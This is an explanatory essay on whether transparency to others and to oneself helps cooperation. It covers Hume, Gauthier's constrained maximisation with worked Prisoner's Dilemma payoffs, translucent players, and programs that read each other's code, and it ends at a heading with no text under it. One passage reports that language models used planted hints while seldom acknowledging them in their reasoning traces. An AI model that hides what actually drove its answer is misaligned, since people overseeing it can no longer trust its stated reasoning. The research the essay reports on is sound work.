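# Transparency to Others and Self-Transparency: Whether Opacity Helps Cooperation and Trust

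## Who can see an agent's reasoning, and who can change it

In the study of cooperation, transparency is the degree to which one agent can tell what another intends or how it decides. The agents may be people, firms, governments or computer programs. An agent can also be more or less transparent to itself. People often don't know why they do what they do, and the same is true of some AI systems. Philosophers and game theorists have long asked whether agents cooperate better when they are transparent to each other. An odder suggestion is that an agent may make a better partner if it isn't fully transparent to itself.

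David Hume gave the standard example of the underlying problem in *Of the obligation of promises* (1740). One farmer's corn is ripe today, and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if they worked together on both days, but once the first farmer's corn is in, he gains nothing by returning the help. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him. Both men lose their harvests, Hume wrote, "for want of mutual confidence and security".

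Suppose the farmer with the ripe corn promises to return the help. His neighbour has to guess what will drive him tomorrow, so it would be useful to look into the farmer's mind and find a settled habit of keeping his word. It is less obvious how much the farmer himself should be able to see or change. If he can inspect the habit, he may find exceptions to it. If he can switch it off, he has a reason to do so as soon as his own corn is safe. We can ask whether his promise would be worth more if he couldn't see what drives him, or if he could see it perfectly well but couldn't change it. These are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

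### Open or closed, to others and to oneself

*Transparency to others* is how well other agents can tell what an agent intends or how it decides. *Self-transparency* is how well the agent can tell what is driving its own decisions. Both come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) applies the philosopher David Gauthier's term "translucent" to human beings, meaning that others read us better than chance but not with certainty. If we ignore the degrees, the two kinds of transparency can combine in four ways.

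Hume's farmers are open both to each other and to themselves. Each knows that neither has any kindness for the other. Their openness does not lead them to cooperate, because that knowledge gives each a good reason not to help the other. An artificial example of both kinds of openness is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to make risky choices. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reviews a finding by Betley and colleagues that such models can describe their taste for risk when asked. Anyone who watches the model choose between gambles can see it too.

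Other motives are visible only to the agent. The psychologist Simine Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person*, tested a model of which traits people judge best in themselves and which their acquaintances judge better. According to the model, people are the better judges of their own hard-to-observe traits, such as neuroticism. A man may worry all night and still behave calmly at work. The nearest artificial case is an experiment by Binder and colleagues, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. This is some evidence that the first model had information about itself that its behaviour didn't reveal, but it isn't conclusive. An observer with more computing power, or with the first model's training data,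 might predict just as well, and *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) treats such outside-observer explanations as a recurring concern in this research. Other experiments point the other way. Song and colleagues compared models' stated judgments of grammar with the probabilities that the models actually assign to sentences, and found that a model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.

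The reverse combination, open to others and closed to oneself, is common. Writing for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reported that people's ratings of their own intelligence and beauty had almost no relation to reality. Some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, so vanity did not explain the errors. Close acquaintances often gave more flattering ratings than people gave themselves, yet they put people in roughly the right order. Language models can be in a similar position. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they sometimes misdescribe the internal mechanisms they use for arithmetic. Researchers, meanwhile, have built decoders that read a model's internal states from outside. An engineer with such a tool may know more about how the model reached an answer than the model can report.

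Finally, a motive can be closed to everybody. A woman takes an instant dislike to a new colleague because his voice resembles that of a teacher she had when she was six. She has forgotten the teacher, and her friends never met him. Experiments with language models provide a less clear example. Researchers planted hints about the answer in the questions they gave the models. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Someone who relied on the trace would therefore usually have missed what produced the answer. The models may still have had access to the hints' influence, since an agent can leave out something it knows. The experimenters could detect the influence because they had planted the hints, so whether a motive is closed depends on who is looking and what means they have.

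Self-transparency, in the sense used here, doesn't require *privileged access* to one's own mind. Philosophers use this term for a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger: you know that you are hungry without watching yourself eat. *Introspection*, likewise, means forming beliefs about one's own mental states by a route closed to outside observers. Agents can be right about themselves without it. Comsa and Shanahan found that a language model could correctly report its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But a different model could infer the temperature just as well from the same prompt and text, so the correct report needed no inside information. For trust, how an agent learns something about itself often matters less than whether it knows it. A farmer who notices from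 his own record that he tends to break promises has learned what his neighbours already knew, and he can plan around it as well as if he had learned it by introspection.

Philosophers also use "transparency" in other senses. In *Dretske on transparency*, Metzinger (2019) calls a conscious state transparent when introspection reaches only its content and not the process that carries it. Richard Moran uses the word for the way people find out what they believe by considering the world rather than their own minds. For example, a person finds out whether she believes that war is coming by considering the state of the world. In *Looking Without to See Within* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, Edward Mark traces this usage to Gareth Evans.

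### Seeing a motive and changing it

None of the four combinations determines whether an agent can change what drives it. *The Friendly Telepath Problems*, which Gunnar Zarncke posted on the forum LessWrong on 15 February 2026, treats this as a separate, third property. The "telepaths" are ordinary people who can partly tell whether you are honest, afraid or likely to keep a commitment. Zarncke observes that people who argue about transparency tend to conflate three things: *opacity to others*, which covers privacy and strategic omission; *opacity to self*, which means not fully knowing what drives you; and *opacity to will*, which means being unable to rewrite your motivations on demand.

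Opacity to will takes away *control over one's motives*, the ability to change one's own dispositions at will. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way, such as cooperating with people who cooperate. A person can have control without self-transparency, or self-transparency without control. A man with a fear of heights usually knows he has it and still can't will it away. A nervous flyer who takes a sedative gets rid of her panic without knowing where it came from. Zarncke argues that the two are linked, because people who don't know why they behave predictably can't systematically change that behavior and so can commit themselves. That is a claim about cause and effect, and it doesn't follow from the definitions.

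Hume wrote that we can no more change our own sentiments than the motions of the heavens. This is about right for an afternoon but surely too strong for a whole lifetime, in which people do lose fears and acquire loyalties. Zarncke took a similar position in the comments under the post, after another user objected that a person might be able to edit a commitment but choose not to. Zarncke granted that people can retrain a habit through reflection and practice, but said this is too slow to use in the middle of a conversation. The speed matters because a partner deciding whether to trust someone cares mainly about what that person can change in the short term.

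Both an artificial agent and its developer might be able to change the agent's dispositions. Whether a language model can steer its own internal states is an open research question, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* investigates. A model's developer can certainly change its dispositions, as researchers did when they trained models to seek risk. A model might be unable to rewrite its own tendency to keep agreements and still lose that tendency overnight because its owner retrained it. Anyone who relies on the model's word is therefore relying on both the model and its owner.

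### A Prisoner's Dilemma with numbers

The farmers' problem is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rose's cap is red and Bill's is blue, and each of them likes the other's colour better. Each must decide whether to hand over a cap without knowing what the other will do.

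Suppose each player values their own cap at 1 and the other player's cap at 3. A player who hands over a cap, or more generally *helps*, then loses 1, and the partner gains 3. If both help, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. If neither helps, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the partner gets 3. Each cell in the table shows the row player's payoff first.

| | Partner helps | Partner defects |
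|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each act of help creates a surplus of 2, so the pair does best when both help. If they took turns exploiting each other, each would average only 1.

Now suppose that neither player can read the other. If Bill helps, Rose gets 2 by helping and 3 by defecting. If Bill defects, she gets −1 by helping and 0 by defecting. Either way, she gets 1 more by defecting, so in game theory terms defection *dominates* cooperation. This holds however much she trusts Bill. If *p* is the probability that Bill helps, her expected payoff is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, from helping and 3*p* from defecting. The difference is always 1, which is what she gives up by helping.

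The calculation assumes that *p* is the same in both expressions. That holds when Bill can't see what Rose is like, because then nothing about her can affect what he does. If he can tell in advance whether she is disposed to help, and acts on what he sees, his probability of helping may depend on her disposition.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The only equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, where a player who switches to helping drops from 0 to −1. If both players help, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one helps, that player can raise their payoff from −1 to 0 by defecting too. Mutual help is therefore unstable, even though each player would get 2 more from it than from mutual defection.

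The difficulty remains when one player moves first, as Hume's farmers do. Once the second farmer has received help, he gets 2 if he returns it and 3 if he doesn't, so he keeps his help to himself. The first farmer foresees this and expects −1 if he helps and 0 if he doesn't, so he doesn't help either.

Both farmers know enough about the harvest and what the other wants, but neither can make a *credible commitment*, a promise or threat that others have reason to believe the speaker will carry out. Social scientists call this inability the *commitment problem*. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) distinguish it from failures of information. They point out that better understanding or communication would not by itself help the players of a Prisoner's Dilemma, who already know everything about the game. They also give the example of a driver who wants to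 cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver would make room if the first could commit to moving on rather than staying in the gap.

A *commitment device* solves the problem by changing what the promiser will later want or be able to do. Some devices remove an option, as when an invading general burns his boats. Others attach a penalty to it. In Hume's account, promising is the second kind, because by convention anyone who says "I promise" and then fails to perform loses the trust of others. In the game above, the second farmer gains 1 by breaking his promise, so any penalty greater than 1 will make him keep it. Losing even one future exchange of help would leave him 2 worse off, so the first farmer can help with confidence. But this only works if the two will meet again or if others will hear about a broken promise. Strangers who deal once and in private face no such penalty, so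 cooperation between them depends on what kind of partner each one is and whether the other can tell.

Reading a partner's mind at that point helps less than it seems to. Hume remarked that people who had no convention of promising couldn't bind themselves even if they perceived each other's thoughts directly, because a mere resolution puts nobody under an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly questions why players whose intentions are fully visible would carry them out when they could benefit from ignoring them. Suppose Bill looks into Rose's mind on Monday, sees a sincere intention to help, and hands over his cap. On Tuesday Rose can still gain 1 by keeping hers. What Bill saw is useful to him only if it is still there on Tuesday, so he needs to see a disposition that Rose won't drop once she has his cap.

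People can't see into each other's minds, so they rely on *signals*, observable acts or traits from which they infer what they can't see. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a student's grades, from which others infer aptitude and interests. Some signals are harder to fake than others. The words "I'll help you tomorrow" are a weak signal because a cheat can say them as easily as an honest person. Zarncke points out that if people could rewrite their fears and attachments at will, a listener would learn less from "I'm scared", and "I care about you" would no longer be a commitment. The feeling might be genuine when the speaker reported it, but the listener would have no reason to count on it the next day.

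## How being readable by others makes cooperation pay

If Bill can see that Rose has a lasting disposition to help, and hands over his cap only because he sees it, then Rose gains more from the disposition than she loses by it. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that people who each pursue their own ends have reason to keep fair agreements, even when breaking one would benefit them.

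Gauthier compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the action that brings her the most, given what she expects others to do, so she defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* does her part in a fair joint plan as long as she expects the others to do theirs. To avoid being exploited, she defects against anyone she expects to defect. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma both can be expected to play tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move. In the last round of a finite series, however, only the constrained maximiser still cooperates, and only if she expects her partner to be a constrained maximiser too.

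In that last round she gives up money. Her disposition still benefits her because people who recognise it include her in arrangements from which they would exclude a straightforward maximiser. As McClennen puts it, she benefits from the opportunities she has to choose, not from the choices she makes.

The argument therefore depends on how visible dispositions are. Others can read a *transparent* agent's disposition with certainty, but can't read an *opaque* agent's at all. Gauthier thinks real people are *translucent*, somewhere in between. In the game with the caps, two transparent constrained maximisers get 2 each, while a transparent straightforward maximiser gets 0 because others see her disposition and won't help her. Among opaque agents, straightforward maximisers do better. Whether others help Rose doesn't depend on her disposition, and she saves 1 each time she keeps her cap.

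### How well partners must read each other

Suppose translucent agents meet at random, and let *r* be the share of them who are constrained maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and both help, getting 2 each. Otherwise both defect and get 0. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for a constrained maximiser with probability *q*. He then exploits her, so she gets −1 and he gets 3. Otherwise both get 0, as do two straightforward maximisers who meet.

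A constrained maximiser can therefore expect 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* from a meeting, and a straightforward maximiser can expect 3*rq*. Constraint pays when

2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 3*rq*.

Dividing by 2*rq* and rearranging gives

*p*/*q* > 1.5 + 0.5(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The ratio *p*/*q* compares how often people recognise cooperators with how often cheats pass for them. The 1.5 is the payoff of 3 that a cheat gets from a cooperator, divided by the 2 that another cooperator gets. The remaining term is the loss from being a cooperator among cheats, and it grows quickly as cooperators become rare. The last two columns of the table show what each disposition earns when *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4.

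| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | Constrained maximiser earns | Straightforward maximiser earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 0.54 |

Gauthier's general formula gives the same answer. He sets the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and for being the victim at 0. If *m* is the payoff from mutual cooperation on that scale and *n* the payoff from mutual defection, his condition is

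*p*/*q* > (1 − *n*)/(*m* − *n*) + *n*(1 − *r*)/[*r*(*m* − *n*)].

Payoffs in the caps game range from −1 to 3, so we add 1 to each and divide by 4. The payoff for mutual help becomes 0.75 and the payoff for mutual defection becomes 0.25. The first fraction is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and the second is 0.5(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The set-up leaves out cases where two constrained maximisers meet but only one recognises the other, so that one helps and the other exploits her by mistake. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to Gauthier's model. It makes little difference in the caps game. Suppose a constrained maximiser trusts another one with probability *s* and wrongly trusts a cheat with probability *e*, and each player judges independently. When she meets another constrained maximiser, she receives help worth 3 with probability *s* and gives up 1 to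 help with probability *s*, so she can expect 2*s*. The condition is the same as before, with *s*/*e* in place of *p*/*q*. This result depends on the payoffs, since in this game one player's help is worth the same whether or not the partner returns it.

With a ratio of 4, constraint is advantageous once more than one person in six is a constrained maximiser. With a ratio below 1.5, it isn't advantageous even if almost everyone is a constrained maximiser. Robert Sugden therefore points out in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that the argument does not establish that cooperation is the better disposition everywhere. Gauthier wrote that in a world of straightforward maximisers "it would not pay to be a constrained maximizer". He thought that a community of mostly fair-minded people would sustain itself, but he relied on what Sugden calls informal speculations to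 claim that we live in such a community and read each other well enough.

### Information that people leak

One reason to expect a fairly high ratio is that people reveal a good deal about how they decide without choosing to, as Nate Soares argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014). In Newcomb's problem, a very good predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that you would also take the thousand dollars beside it. Soares argues that most dealings between people have a similar structure. We form impressions of strangers almost at once from their faces, posture and tone of voice, and we decide whom to hire or live with partly on those impressions. Other people's treatment of us therefore already reflects a rough forecast of what we will do.

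Soares mentions two unreliable acquaintances who couldn't hold down jobs and blamed bad luck. Each thought he was taking the best available action whenever he let someone down. Neither could seem reliable while behaving unreliably, and Soares thinks both would have gained from becoming trustworthy.

But the argument works only if a change in someone's disposition would also change what they leak. Suppose people with deep voices are more honest than average. Rose's partners can use her voice to predict what she will do, but becoming honest won't deepen it, so she gains nothing from their prediction by reforming. After a reader raised this kind of objection, Soares amended the post to require that a person who was going to act differently would also have leaked different information. It is an open question how much of what we read in faces and voices meets that requirement.

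### When players only believe that others can read them

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) use a related idea to explain why people cooperate in laboratory games. The term "translucent players" comes from earlier work by Halpern and Rafael Pass. Standard game theory assumes that if one player changes her mind, the other's action stays the same, but a translucent player believes the other may notice her change of mind.

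Suppose Rose intends to help. She thinks Bill will help with probability *β*. She also thinks that if she switches to defecting, he will notice with probability *α* and defect too. Helping costs her *c*, and his help is worth *b* to her. If she helps, she expects *βb* − *c*. If she switches, the chance that he helps falls from *β* to (1 − *α*)*β*, so she expects (1 − *α*)*βb*. Helping is a *best response*, an action that does at least as well as any other given her beliefs, when *βb* − *c* ≥ (1 − *α*)*βb*. This simplifies to

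*αβb* ≥ *c*.

With the caps, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, so *αβ* must be at least one third for helping to do as well as defecting. If Rose thinks Bill will help with probability 0.8 and would notice a switch half the time, she expects 1.4 from helping and 1.2 from defecting. If she thinks he would notice only 40% of the time, she expects 1.44 from defecting, so she keeps her cap. When *α* is 0, the game is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always yields 1 more than helping.

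This differs from Gauthier's account in two respects. The model assumes that others may detect a change of plan rather than a standing disposition, and only Rose's belief that Bill can detect it matters, even if he can't. Because only the belief matters, Capraro and Halpern can apply the model to experiments in which anonymous strangers play over computers without seeing each other. They argue that people get used to being partly readable in daily life and carry the belief into the laboratory, where it is arguably out of place. They cite a finding by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues that liars overestimate how easily others detect their lies, and studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people litter less or give more. This evidence is indirect, since a picture of eyes may simply remind people of a rule. Capraro and Halpern say that experimenters still need to find out whether players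 believe they are translucent, and how large *α* is.

The model reproduces six regularities that experimenters had already found in four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperate more when the benefit is large compared with the cost. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers claim compensation for identical luggage that an airline damaged, and whoever claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense. People cooperate less, by claiming less than the maximum, when the bonus is larger. In the Public Goods game, players pay into a pot that grows and is then shared equally. Contributions rise with the return on each dollar and with the number of players. In Bertrand competition, a price war between firms, firms keep to a high price less often when there are more of them and when the lowest permitted price is higher.

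Larger groups make cooperation easier in the Public Goods game but harder in the price war. In a Public Goods game with *N* players, where each dollar contributed returns *ρ* dollars to every player, the proof in Capraro and Halpern's full version of *Translucent Players* (2018) gives *αβρ*(*N* − 1) ≥ 1 − *ρ* as the condition for contributing to be a best response. If *α* is 0.3, *β* is 0.5 and *ρ* is 0.4, the condition is met once there are 11 players, because a larger group contains more people who might notice a defection and withdraw their own money. In the price war, a firm that charges the high price sells only if all its rivals do the same. If *β* is 0.9, the firm can expect this 90% of the time with one rival but only about 39% of the time with nine. Several other theories do not predict one or both of these effects.

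The model also fits an odd finding by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, 90% of players defected overall when they knew what their partner had done, but only 63% did when they didn't know. Once the partner has moved, switching to defection can no longer affect the partner's choice, so a translucent player has no reason left to cooperate.

But by that reasoning everyone who knows their partner's choice should defect, and a tenth of the players did not. The model also can't explain why many people contribute exactly half in Public Goods games, because it assumes for convenience that everyone expects others to cooperate fully or not at all. It predicts the direction of effects but not their size, and it has to assume that beliefs about *α* and *β* vary widely across the population. A model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which players care about total welfare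 and about whoever ends up worst off, also predicts all six regularities. So we can't tell from the regularities whether people help because they fear that others will notice a defection or because they care about others. Capraro and Halpern think there are probably several causes.

### Why not just look like a cooperator?

A straightforward maximiser would do best if she could look constrained and then defect. McClennen grants that she would prefer this, but replies that transparent agents can't do it. Translucent agents sometimes can, and the formula shows how often they can succeed before constraint stops being the better strategy. If cooperators recognise each other 80% of the time and make up half the population, constraint does better than straightforward maximising as long as cheats pass for cooperators less than 40% of the time. If cooperators make up a tenth of the population, that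 limit falls to about 13%. If cheats could fake constraint perfectly, the ratio of the recognition rate to the cheats' success rate would fall to 1, and constraint would never do better.

That calculation assumes that faking does not reduce a cheat's payoff. Suppose instead that keeping up the appearance reduces it by *k* per meeting. With half the population constrained and *p* and *q* both at 0.8, a constrained maximiser expects a payoff of 0.4 and a cheat expects 1.2 − *k*, so even perfect fakers do worse than constrained maximisers once *k* exceeds 0.8. The economist Robert Frank based a model of emotional signs on the idea that some appearances are hard to produce without the feeling behind them.

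*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers only if their gains from cooperating outweigh their losses from being exploited. Gauthier left out these losses in an early version of his argument, where he reasoned that constrained maximisers must do better because only they have some chance of entering into agreements. The article adds that players must not only be able to detect each other's dispositions, but also have common knowledge of how well each of them can do it, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. For example, Rose may read Bill perfectly and still not cooperate if she suspects that he can't read her.

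The same article describes a subtler rival to the constrained maximiser, an agent who cooperates with cooperators and defects only when doing so won't make others less willing to cooperate with him. Such a person might return a lost wallet whenever anyone could have seen him find it. When players meet repeatedly and can see each other's past moves, agents like this can sustain cooperation through the threat that one defection will end it for everybody. The threat does no harm as long as nobody has to carry it out. So people who expect to keep dealing with each other can cooperate without Gauthier's special disposition. The disposition makes a difference in one-off, private dealings, where partners also know the least about each other.

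### Partners who are choosing too

Gauthier asks which disposition a rational person would choose, taking other people's dispositions as fixed. Jordan Howard Sobel questions this in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (1993) because the others may be choosing too, and their dispositions may depend on hers. Franssen similarly argues that Gauthier's reasoning fits a single rational actor who enters a population that merely follows rules. When two rational actors face each other, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

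Suppose Bill and Rose each pick a disposition before they play the caps game, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2. If both pick constraint, each expects 1.6. If only Rose picks it, she expects −0.2 and Bill 0.6. If neither does, both get 0. Each does better with constraint only if the other picks it too, so there are two equilibria, one in which both are constrained and one in which neither is. Both players prefer the first, but Rose can't infer from that alone what Bill will pick. The population share *r* is now her estimate of how likely Bill is to pick constraint, when he has to make the same estimate about her.

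Even after two people have become constrained maximisers and know it, a similar gap remains. Each will help if the other will, which is consistent with both helping and with neither helping. (Programs that read each other's code before they play have the same problem.) Sugden gives the example of two footballers who must both go left or both go right to have a chance of scoring. Going right gives them an 11% chance and going left 10%. A player who asks only "What should I do, given what he will do?" has no decisive reason to go right, even though it seems the obvious choice, because right is better only if his team-mate also goes right. Sugden's remedy is for each player to ask "What should we do?" He reads constrained maximisation as a form of this *team reasoning*, in which each person works out the best joint plan and then does her part. On this reading the two equilibria are less of a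 worry, though a player still needs some assurance that her partner reasons as part of the team.

Sobel also argues that constraint isn't always best for transparent agents. In his example three people, Row, Column and Level, face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Row and Column are constrained and Level is not, and everyone knows it. Level will defect, but Row and Column still cooperate because they get 3 each that way, compared with 2 each if all three defect. If Row stopped being constrained, Column would get only 1 by cooperating alone, so Column would defect too and Row's payoff would drop to 2. Row therefore does better to stay constrained, and so does Column. Level doesn't need to join them, because he benefits from their cooperation without contributing, even though they know he will defect.

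In *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?* (1996), Sobel argues that nothing in Gauthier's definition requires the cooperators to shut Level out. Sometimes they can't, for instance when the joint product is clean air. Being readable protects cooperation much better in a pair than in a group, because in a pair either person can punish the other for defecting without withholding help from anyone else.

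### Whether the later act is rational

Even if this argument is right and Rose has good reason to be constrained, she would still gain 1 on Tuesday by keeping her own cap once she has Bill's. Many philosophers accept that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but deny that this makes it rational to act on it. Nuclear deterrence is the standard hard case. A government has an excellent reason to be disposed to retaliate, because the disposition may prevent an attack. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliation kills millions of people and prevents nothing. Derek Parfit and Gregory Kavka both objected to the step from a useful disposition to a rational act.

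Sobel illustrates the distinction with someone who is sure that wealth comes only to people who don't want it. She would be better off without the desire for wealth, but the desire may be perfectly rational, since she might still have it however much she thought about what wealth is and makes possible. Sobel thinks that whether a way of choosing is rational is likewise a separate question from whether a person benefits from having it.

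Duncan MacIntosh took the objection further, arguing that even if acts did inherit their rationality from the disposition behind them, Rose would have good reason on Tuesday to change her disposition. Bill has handed over his cap by then, so constraint has served its purpose. If the best disposition is the one that benefits her most from now on, she should go back to straightforward maximising, and keeping her own cap will then be rational even by Gauthier's standard.

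Richard Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, replies that nothing relevant has changed between Monday and Tuesday. Rose adopted her policy for situations in which someone has trusted her and she could gain by letting him down. Dean finds it perverse to say that the best policy for a situation becomes wrong merely because the situation arises. He allows that other changes might make it wrong, such as people becoming much harder to read. He also notes that Rose can exploit Bill only if Bill has misjudged what she will do. The awkward cases for constraint therefore depend on somebody's mistake, whereas straightforward maximisers do badly even when everyone reads everyone else perfectly.

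Dean's reply seems right about what Rose should have planned, but less decisive about what she has reason to do now. If Bill's reading of her really depended on what she would do on Tuesday, she would not have received his cap if she had been going to keep hers. That is a strong reason to be the sort of person who hands her cap over, but Rose already has Bill's. Dean's reply will therefore satisfy people who judge whole policies, but not people who judge actions by their results from this moment on. McClennen tries to avoid choosing between these views with a theory of *resolute choice*, on which a rational person can carry out an earlier plan without acting against her present preferences.

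The dispute has limited importance for predicting how people behave. If a tendency to keep agreements benefits people on balance, they may acquire it and act on it whether or not philosophers call the act rational. According to Sugden, Gauthier himself treats the choice of a disposition as a heuristic device for asking which disposition serves a person best, so nobody needs to have actually chosen one.

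The calculation does not depend on what agents know about themselves, because *r*, *p* and *q* describe only how common a disposition is and how well partners detect it. Suppose a man thinks of himself as ruthless but has never let anyone down. His neighbours know him better than he does, and they will lend him their tools. If he came to see himself accurately but stayed the same otherwise, they would be just as willing to lend. Capraro and Halpern do assume self-knowledge in their formal model, where each player is certain of his own strategy and beliefs, but they do not compare this with a case in which players lack it.

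MacIntosh's objection depends on whether Rose has enough control over her disposition to drop it between Monday and Tuesday. Seeing the disposition clearly might help her drop it, or it might only show her that she will keep her word.

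## Programs that read each other's code, wholly or in part

Suppose Rose and Bill each write a computer program to decide whether to hand over a cap. They submit the programs to a machine, which gives each program the other's text and then carries out their decisions. Bill's program can read Rose's disposition in full, and Rose can't revise it after submitting it. MacIntosh's objection no longer applies, because she has no choice left to make on Tuesday.

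Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games of this kind. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player gains by submitting a different one. His one-line program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which later authors call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It relies on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

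With the caps, two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. If Rose submits anything else, the texts differ, Bill's CliqueBot defects, and she gets 0 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a game that Rose and Bill play only once. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, since Rose can't improve on 0 if Bill submits a program that always defects.

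Tennenholtz extended the result to all games with finitely many players and actions. Programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if everyone else tried to minimize their payoff. Each program plays its assigned strategy if all the texts match, and otherwise punishes whoever submitted something different. Game theorists already knew similar results for repeated games, where players punish a deviation in later rounds. Programs can punish it in the same round because they detect it before they act. The outcomes needn't be fair. Bill's program could always hand over his cap while Rose's hands over hers half the time, so she expects 2.5 and he expects 0.5. Bill has no better option if any other program would get him 0.

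CliqueBot is fragile because it defects against any program that differs from it by even a comma, so the players must agree on the exact text beforehand. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the result, much like tit-for-tat in a repeated game. The small chance of cooperating without simulating stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

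### Programs that look for a proof

A more flexible program can examine what the other program will do, however its code is written. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analysed one that later work calls DupocBot. It searches every possible proof of up to *k* characters for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

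No opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only when it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. It defects against a program that always defects, since no such proof exists. A program that always cooperates is easy to prove cooperative, so DupocBot cooperates with it as long as *k* is large enough to fit the proof.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other when *k* is large, though this outcome is harder to predict. Like two of Gauthier's constrained maximisers, each will cooperate if the other will. The first copy needs a proof that the second will cooperate, but the second will cooperate only if it finds a proof about the first, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks what would happen, about 95% guessed that the search would run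 out and both copies would defect.

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. "Both copies cooperate" is such a statement. If it had a short enough proof, each copy would find the proof and cooperate, and anyone can check this from the code without knowing whether the proof exists. The theorem therefore implies that the proof does exist, so both copies cooperate.

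The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *S* be the sentence "If *S* has a proof, both copies cooperate."

1. Suppose *S* has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that *S* has one. Combining this with *S* itself gives a proof that both copies cooperate.
2. Each copy finds that proof and cooperates.
3. So if *S* has a proof, both copies cooperate. This is exactly what *S* states, so steps 1 and 2 amount to a proof of *S*.
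4. Since *S* has a proof, both copies cooperate, and the whole argument is a proof of this that the copies can find.

Because proof length is limited, the result holds only above some value of *k*. Critch and colleagues also describe a version that does not require certainty. It cooperates with probability *q* once it has proved that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. If *q* is 0.95, two copies both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

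The same logic can also produce defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It seems friendlier than DupocBot because it cooperates by default. But a proof that two CupodBots will both defect would make them both defect, and by the same logic this means they can find such a proof, so they defect. Critch and colleagues think this could apply to human institutions. Two companies that cooperate only because neither understands the other may stop once they can see how the other works. They suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other side will.

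Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but couldn't prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved it with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. They built a proof system that treats the two words alike, so every proof has a mirror image of the same length. One program's search therefore succeeds exactly when the other's does, and the two programs take opposite actions. DupocBot must be the one that defects, because no program can exploit it.

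They also found a mistake in the earlier work. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, and they thought it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large *k*, it defects against everyone. If it defects, the statement "if I cooperate, you defect" is trivially true because it doesn't cooperate, and Löb's theorem then implies that it does defect. So even specialists with the complete code of a very short program misjudged what it would do.

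DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, in at most *k* characters, that its opponent will cooperate. It therefore defects against an opponent that would have cooperated but whose code is too tangled to analyse within that limit, just as it does against one that would have defected.

### When a change of behaviour leaves no trace

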